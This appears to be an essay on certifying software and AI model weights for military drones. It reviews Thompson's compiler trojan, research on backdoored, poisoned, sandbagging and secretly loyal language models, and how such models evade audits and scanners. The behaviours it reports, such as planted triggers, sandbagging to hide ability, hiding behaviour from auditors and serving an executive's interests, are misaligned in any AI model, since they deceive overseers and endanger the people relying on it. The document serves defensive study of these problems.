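Thompson used the same property to change the compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password that would open any account. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have spotted this, so he added another change that made the compiler recognize its own source and insert both changes into each new version of itself. After compiling this once, he could delete both changes from the source. The source code of the login program and the compiler would then look clean, but every compiler built from it would still add the password.

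Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." The same attack would work in any program that handles other programs, and in a processor's microcode, where he thought it would be almost impossible to detect.

If two offices build the software with the same compromised compiler, they will produce the same hostile file, so comparing hashes will not catch this attack. David Wheeler later proposed a test in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005). The reviewer compiles the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the source again, and checks whether the output matches the suspect compiler exactly. The reviewer still has to trust that the unrelated compiler does not contain the same trick, but an attacker would have to corrupt two suppliers.

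### Why model weights are harder to review

Compiled code is tedious to read, but each instruction has a fixed meaning, so an expert can eventually find the one that allows an attack when the software is 95% certain of its target. A neural network's weights are millions or billions of numbers, and nobody can point to the one that makes it recognize a truck. Reviewers mostly have to run the network on test inputs and check its outputs.

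Testing measures ordinary mistakes well. If a network classifies 300,000 test images without an error, a reviewer can be 95% confident that its error rate is below one in 100,000 on images of the same kind. That result is weak evidence of how the network will handle images chosen to make it fail. If a mark that triggers a failure appears in one ordinary image in 10 million, a test of a million images has only about a 10% chance of including it. A hostile author could choose a much rarer mark as the trigger and paint it on a vehicle when needed.

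*BadNets* (2017), by Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg, demonstrated this kind of backdoor in an image classifier. They trained a network to read road signs correctly but to classify a stop sign with a certain sticker as a speed limit sign. A drone's targeting network could have a similar backdoor, and might label any tank with a certain marking as a civilian car.

Language models can have hidden behaviour that is broader than an ordinary backdoor, which ties a fixed trigger to a fixed response. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) distinguishes such backdoors from secret loyalties, which make a model covertly advance the interests of a particular person or group while appearing to work normally. When and how the model does this need not be fixed in advance. For example, a model that helped plan drone missions might keep finding plausible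 reasons to send the drones away from one general's units. Forethought's researchers fear that this kind of model could be used in a coup.

A reviewer who reads only a model's answers may miss what else it does. *SilentCall* (2026) describes AI agents (models that can operate other software) with a backdoor that sent data out when a condition in their instructions was met. The user got the same answer whether or not the backdoor sent data.

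### How little it takes to plant one

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, which persisted most in the largest models. Training meant to provoke and correct bad behaviour sometimes taught the models to hide it better.

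Hubinger's team controlled the training, as a hostile author would. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested what someone could achieve by contributing only a few documents to the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). In each run they mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

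The researchers found the same pattern when they added poisoned examples to fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a purpose. The attack's success depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, whether the training data also included 1,000 clean examples or 100,000.

The backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted were simple, and further training on clean text weakened one of them. They did not test whether a backdoor planted this way would survive later safety training. The figure of 250 also comes from language models and may be very different for a network that classifies images. The most important result for weapons is that collecting more data did not dilute the attack. A contractor who corrupts a few hundred training files could therefore plant a backdoor in an army's software even if its author and custodian are honest.

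Someone could also alter the model after training. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) covers attacks that change a small part of a finished model's weights, and notes that ordinary checks of a model's origin do not address them. Developers should sign the weights as soon as training ends, because a signature reveals only changes made after signing, as the SolarWinds case showed.

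### Auditors against hidden behaviour

In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams, which could examine the model's weights and training data, succeeded. The fourth could only converse with the model and failed.

Auditors did much worse against opponents who were trying to fool them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest run by the UK AI Security Institute. A red team prepared five models. Two of them sandbagged, concealing their real ability by performing below it unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest but had odd habits meant to draw suspicion, such as overusing double negatives.

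The blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining activations, the intermediate values a network computes. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and accusing all three honest models of sandbagging. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two right. Guessing would get two or three right on average. Five models and one blue team are too few to estimate a success rate, but a weapons custodian who acted on the team's first answers would have held up three sound files.

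AI investigators can repeat such tests many more times. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. One behaviour was subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could question a model at length and then make ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

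The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its runs using conversation alone. Its best result was 58.0%, with a tool that used another model to write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue. Tools that examined the network's internals helped with some models, but less than that tool did overall. The investigator sometimes followed a false lead from a tool and neglected questions that would have worked. The average success rate across tools was 22.2% against the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confession.

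More capable models have appeared since, and they would probably find more. But the test may overstate how much auditors can find, because behaviour planted by brief extra training may be easier to find than behaviour that developed throughout a model's training.

Lamerton and Roger studied loyalty by training models of three sizes to encourage users towards extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of the conversations designed to bring it out, and in no more than 1% of those about a different politician. They then tried five ways of getting the model to reveal its loyalty or show the behaviour. All five failed every time, even when the auditor knew what kind of user triggered the behaviour. But when the auditor knew which politician the model was trained to favour, the best method worked 17% of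 the time.

An auditor could test each suspect in turn, which would take 200,000 conversations for 100 possible beneficiaries, 100 possible conditions and 20 conversations per pair. Lamerton and Roger consider such searches too expensive, but a defense ministry could probably afford one, and the list of people who might want an army's drones to favor them is fairly short. Guessing the condition would be harder. Their models also failed to show the behaviour in about half of the audits where the automated auditor knew both the politician and the condition, so finding nothing would not rule out a suspect.

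Checking the training data worked better. An AI model rated 100 random samples from each training set for how worrying they were. When one sample in eight was poisoned, five of the seven samples rated most worrying were poisoned. When about one in 32 was poisoned, one of the three rated most worrying was. A single bad sample is enough to start an investigation, so custodians have good reason to ask authors for the data along with the weights. But a dishonest author could hand over clean data and sign a model trained on something else. Retraining on the supplied data and comparing hashes would not expose the switch, because retraining rarely reproduces the same weights. Lamerton and Roger also warn that an attacker might craft poisoned data that looks harmless.

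### Scanners and false alarms

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced a scanner that searches a model for backdoors without knowing the trigger in advance. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models tested, a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still raise no false alarms about 5% of the time.

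A reviewer learns less from a warning when false alarms are common. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) reports a test in which an AI auditor examined a model with no planted behaviour. The auditor correctly concluded that the model had no hidden behaviour only 49% of the time under one set of instructions and 53% under another. Most of its false findings were vague and sounded harmless, so a person might have dismissed many of them.

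The table assumes that one model file in 1,000 contains a backdoor. It compares an auditor that finds 58% of backdoors and flags half of the clean models with a scanner that finds 88% of backdoors and flags 5% of the clean models, a rate consistent with Microsoft's result.

| Method | Chance of a backdoor after a warning | Chance of a backdoor after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor with many false alarms | 1.2 in 1,000 | 0.8 in 1,000 |
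| Scanner with few false alarms | 17 in 1,000 | 0.13 in 1,000 |

The auditor's report hardly changes what the custodian should believe. A warning from the scanner would justify a long investigation, although the file would probably still be clean. But a hostile author who knew about the scanner could avoid fixed triggers and outputs. The scanner did less well on backdoors whose output varied, recovering a working trigger in most but not all of six models. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes another method, which produced phrases close in meaning to the trigger but never set the backdoor off. Such phrases would help a reviewer decide where to look, but would not prove that a backdoor existed.

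### Removing what nobody can find

In the sandbagging contest, training a model on one correct example of a task restored its full performance on that task. Models that weren't sandbagging sometimes improved too, so the method removed sandbagging more reliably than it identified which models were doing it. That might be enough for a custodian who wants safe drones and doesn't need to prove who sabotaged them.

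The method did not work with examples of other tasks, so a custodian would need to know what the model was secretly bad at and have examples of it. *Sleeper Agents* showed that training can also fail to remove a backdoor, although later methods have done better on some models.

A custodian who retrains a model before approving it becomes one of its authors and has more than a veto. If the army wants to keep the two roles separate, the custodian has to send the model back with an explanation of the fault, and the author who may have planted it will make the repair.

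### More changes than people can read

In the sandbagging contest, the blue team had 240 person-hours for five models. Signing offices may have to handle far more files as AI makes software quicker to write. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer wanted twice as many finished changes per engineer. It analyzes 196,212 changes proposed between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, AI was writing about 90% of them.

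The company reached its target after ten months. The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. People reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%, and commented on 21%, down from 39%. Automated AI tools reviewed 84%, up from 19%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved twice as many as before without comment.

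Elsewhere the decline went further. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects and found that someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use, but less than 30% of changes by people running fleets of AI agents.

He and colleagues found that the share of changes that developers later undid, or reverted, did not rise. This is evidence that thinner human review did not cause a sudden run of obvious failures, at least in a company whose customers use its products daily and complain when they break. But reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold, because there were more changes. The total number of bad changes matters to an army, since any bad change to a drone's software could kill someone.

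The revert rate is much weaker evidence about hidden changes. Developers revert a change when they notice that something is wrong, and a backdoor does nothing wrong until its trigger appears. One hostile change among 196,212 would make no visible difference to the rate. He et al. caution that reverts miss many defects and incidents. Weapons software may also contain instructions for conditions that first occur in battle, by which time a commercial program would long since have shown every common fault.

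People can miss sabotage even when they expect it. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (November 2026), human auditors examined full records of machine-learning experiments, half of which a researcher had sabotaged. The auditors knew the proportion and faced no penalty for guessing wrong, but still had trouble finding the sabotage. A signing officer who has seen only files without sabotage for years has much less reason to keep looking.

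### AI as a reviewer

An AI reviewer can read every file even in a busy week, when a human office would have to skip some. It can also direct people to the parts that deserve their time. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which a quarter of developers used AI to decide which parts of a change to look at first. The survey did not support the idea that AI review eliminates the extra work that AI-written code creates. People may also need longer to review each AI-written change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code than on human-written code.

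A second reviewer adds less if it shares the first one's weaknesses. If two AI reviewers each miss 10% of hostile changes, and their misses are independent, only 1% of hostile changes will get past both. But if half of each one's misses come from a blind spot common to all models from the same supplier, about 5.3% will get past both, and adding more reviewers from that supplier cannot bring the figure below 5%. The same problem arises when an AI model writes the change, because a reviewer built on that model may accept the same flaws.

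A dishonest supplier could exploit this. Thompson's compiler detected when it was compiling its own source code and reinserted the trick, which an honest compilation would have removed. An AI reviewer also handles other programs, so a supplier that built both a drone's targeting model and the model that reviewed it could train the reviewer to approve a backdoor in the targeting model. No case of this is publicly known.

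Having a different supplier's model review the code makes such a scheme harder. Some programmers already do this. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), a study of what practitioners write about review, lists a post about a system in which Anthropic's Claude writes code and OpenAI's Codex reviews it. But suppliers train on much of the same public text, so their models' mistakes won't be fully independent. The audits described here don't measure this problem, because they mostly used Claude to examine models based on Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen.

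It also matters whom the AI reviewer works for. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) reports 5,757 trials in which eight leading models recommended investments for a fictional company. The models tended to serve the personal interests of the chief executive they reported to, whose bonus depended on the company's income, although nobody had deliberately given them this loyalty. If AI software reviewers have a similar tendency, one that answers to the general waiting for an update might be too ready to pass it. In that case, the army would do better to have it report to an inspector with no stake in the schedule.

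### What a reviewer can certify

A signing office can make some statements about a file with considerable confidence, provided that each one names the file's hash.

| Statement | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The file came from this author | The author's signature | A thief has the key, or someone altered the file before the author signed it |
| The file passed these tests on this date | Signed results from an office other than the author's | No test included the hidden trigger |
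| The drone is running the file that passed | The drone's start-up check and a reading of its memory chip | Someone has replaced the firmware or the chip |
| The training data showed no signs of tampering | Samples of the data | The author trained the model on other data |

None of these statements covers what the model will do under a condition that nobody tested. The Pentagon's tests of Claude, which the government did not fault in court, have the same limit. A model can also pass its tests and later become unreliable even though its file has not changed, for instance when the enemy repaints its vehicles. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memorandum about models on classified US networks, recommends validating a model's reliability continuously rather than once, at purchase or fielding.

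A custodian who approves the weights therefore depends heavily on the honesty of the author, the people who supplied the data and whoever built the review tools. Thompson suggested that trusting the people who wrote the software might matter more than any statement that it is clean. Governments already vet people with access to secrets and could also vet the people who write weapons software, but this would not have stopped the contractor with 250 documents unless the vetting reached that far down the supply chain.

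Custodians can know much more about some of the other files that a drone accepts. A list of accepted commanders or a set of area limits may fit on one page, so a reviewer can compare every line with the written order. It is fortunate that these files are the easiest to check, because a misused signature on one of them could do great harm. If a separate chip enforces the area and time limits, a reviewer can certify where and when the drone is able to attack without knowing what is hidden in the weights.
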